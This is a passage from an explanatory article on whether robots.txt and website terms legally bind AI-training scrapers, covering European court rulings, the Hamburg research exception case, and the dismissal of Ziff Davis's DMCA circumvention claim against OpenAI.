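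Other European courts have disagreed about how much an owner has to do to opt out. In late 2024, an Amsterdam court held that automated systems must be able to detect and process the opt-out in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a scraping ban in a policy published as an ordinary web page. Neither case was about AI training, as Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* points out.

The Hamburg ruling isn't final either. The judges allowed a further appeal because the legal questions are important, according to heise's *AI Training*, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Until that court rules, an owner who wants to opt out in Germany is much safer using robots.txt than relying on a sentence in the site's terms.

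A robots.txt file would not have helped Kneschke, however well written, because the research exception applies even when a site opts out. Some people who design these signals accept such exceptions. *AIPREF update*, a post about the working group's progress, argues that "overriding interests" will sometimes make it right to ignore a preference.

### The US ruling in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

American copyright law has no equivalent of the EU opt-out. A company that trains on a site's text without permission usually argues that this is fair use, which doesn't depend on whether the owner objected in robots.txt. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and IGN, tried to give robots.txt legal force when it sued OpenAI in April 2025. It argued that by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files, OpenAI had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing technical access controls.

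Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed that claim in December 2025. The Act protects measures that "effectively" control access, meaning that a visitor normally has to do something the owner has authorised, such as entering a password, to get the work. A server delivers a page whether or not the visitor has read robots.txt. Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control who walks on the lawn. He also found that merely disregarding such a request doesn't count as circumventing it.

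The ruling is consistent with the statement in RFC 9309 that its rules don't authorise access, and with the later decision in Reddit's suit, where another New York judge let a claim proceed because Google's SearchGuard is designed to keep programs out. By the same reasoning, the shared training line would be even less likely to count as an access control, because it contains no request to stay away.

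The dismissal doesn't make it legal to copy pages that robots.txt disallows. Ziff Davis's main claims, for copyright infringement, continued. Evidence that OpenAI knew of an objection could still matter to whether any infringement was wilful. Other judges can disagree with Stein, because one trial court's decision doesn't bind another. Ziff Davis would normally have to wait for a final judgment to appeal. Meanwhile, an American publisher that wants the Act's protection needs a barrier that its server enforces, such as a login or paywall.
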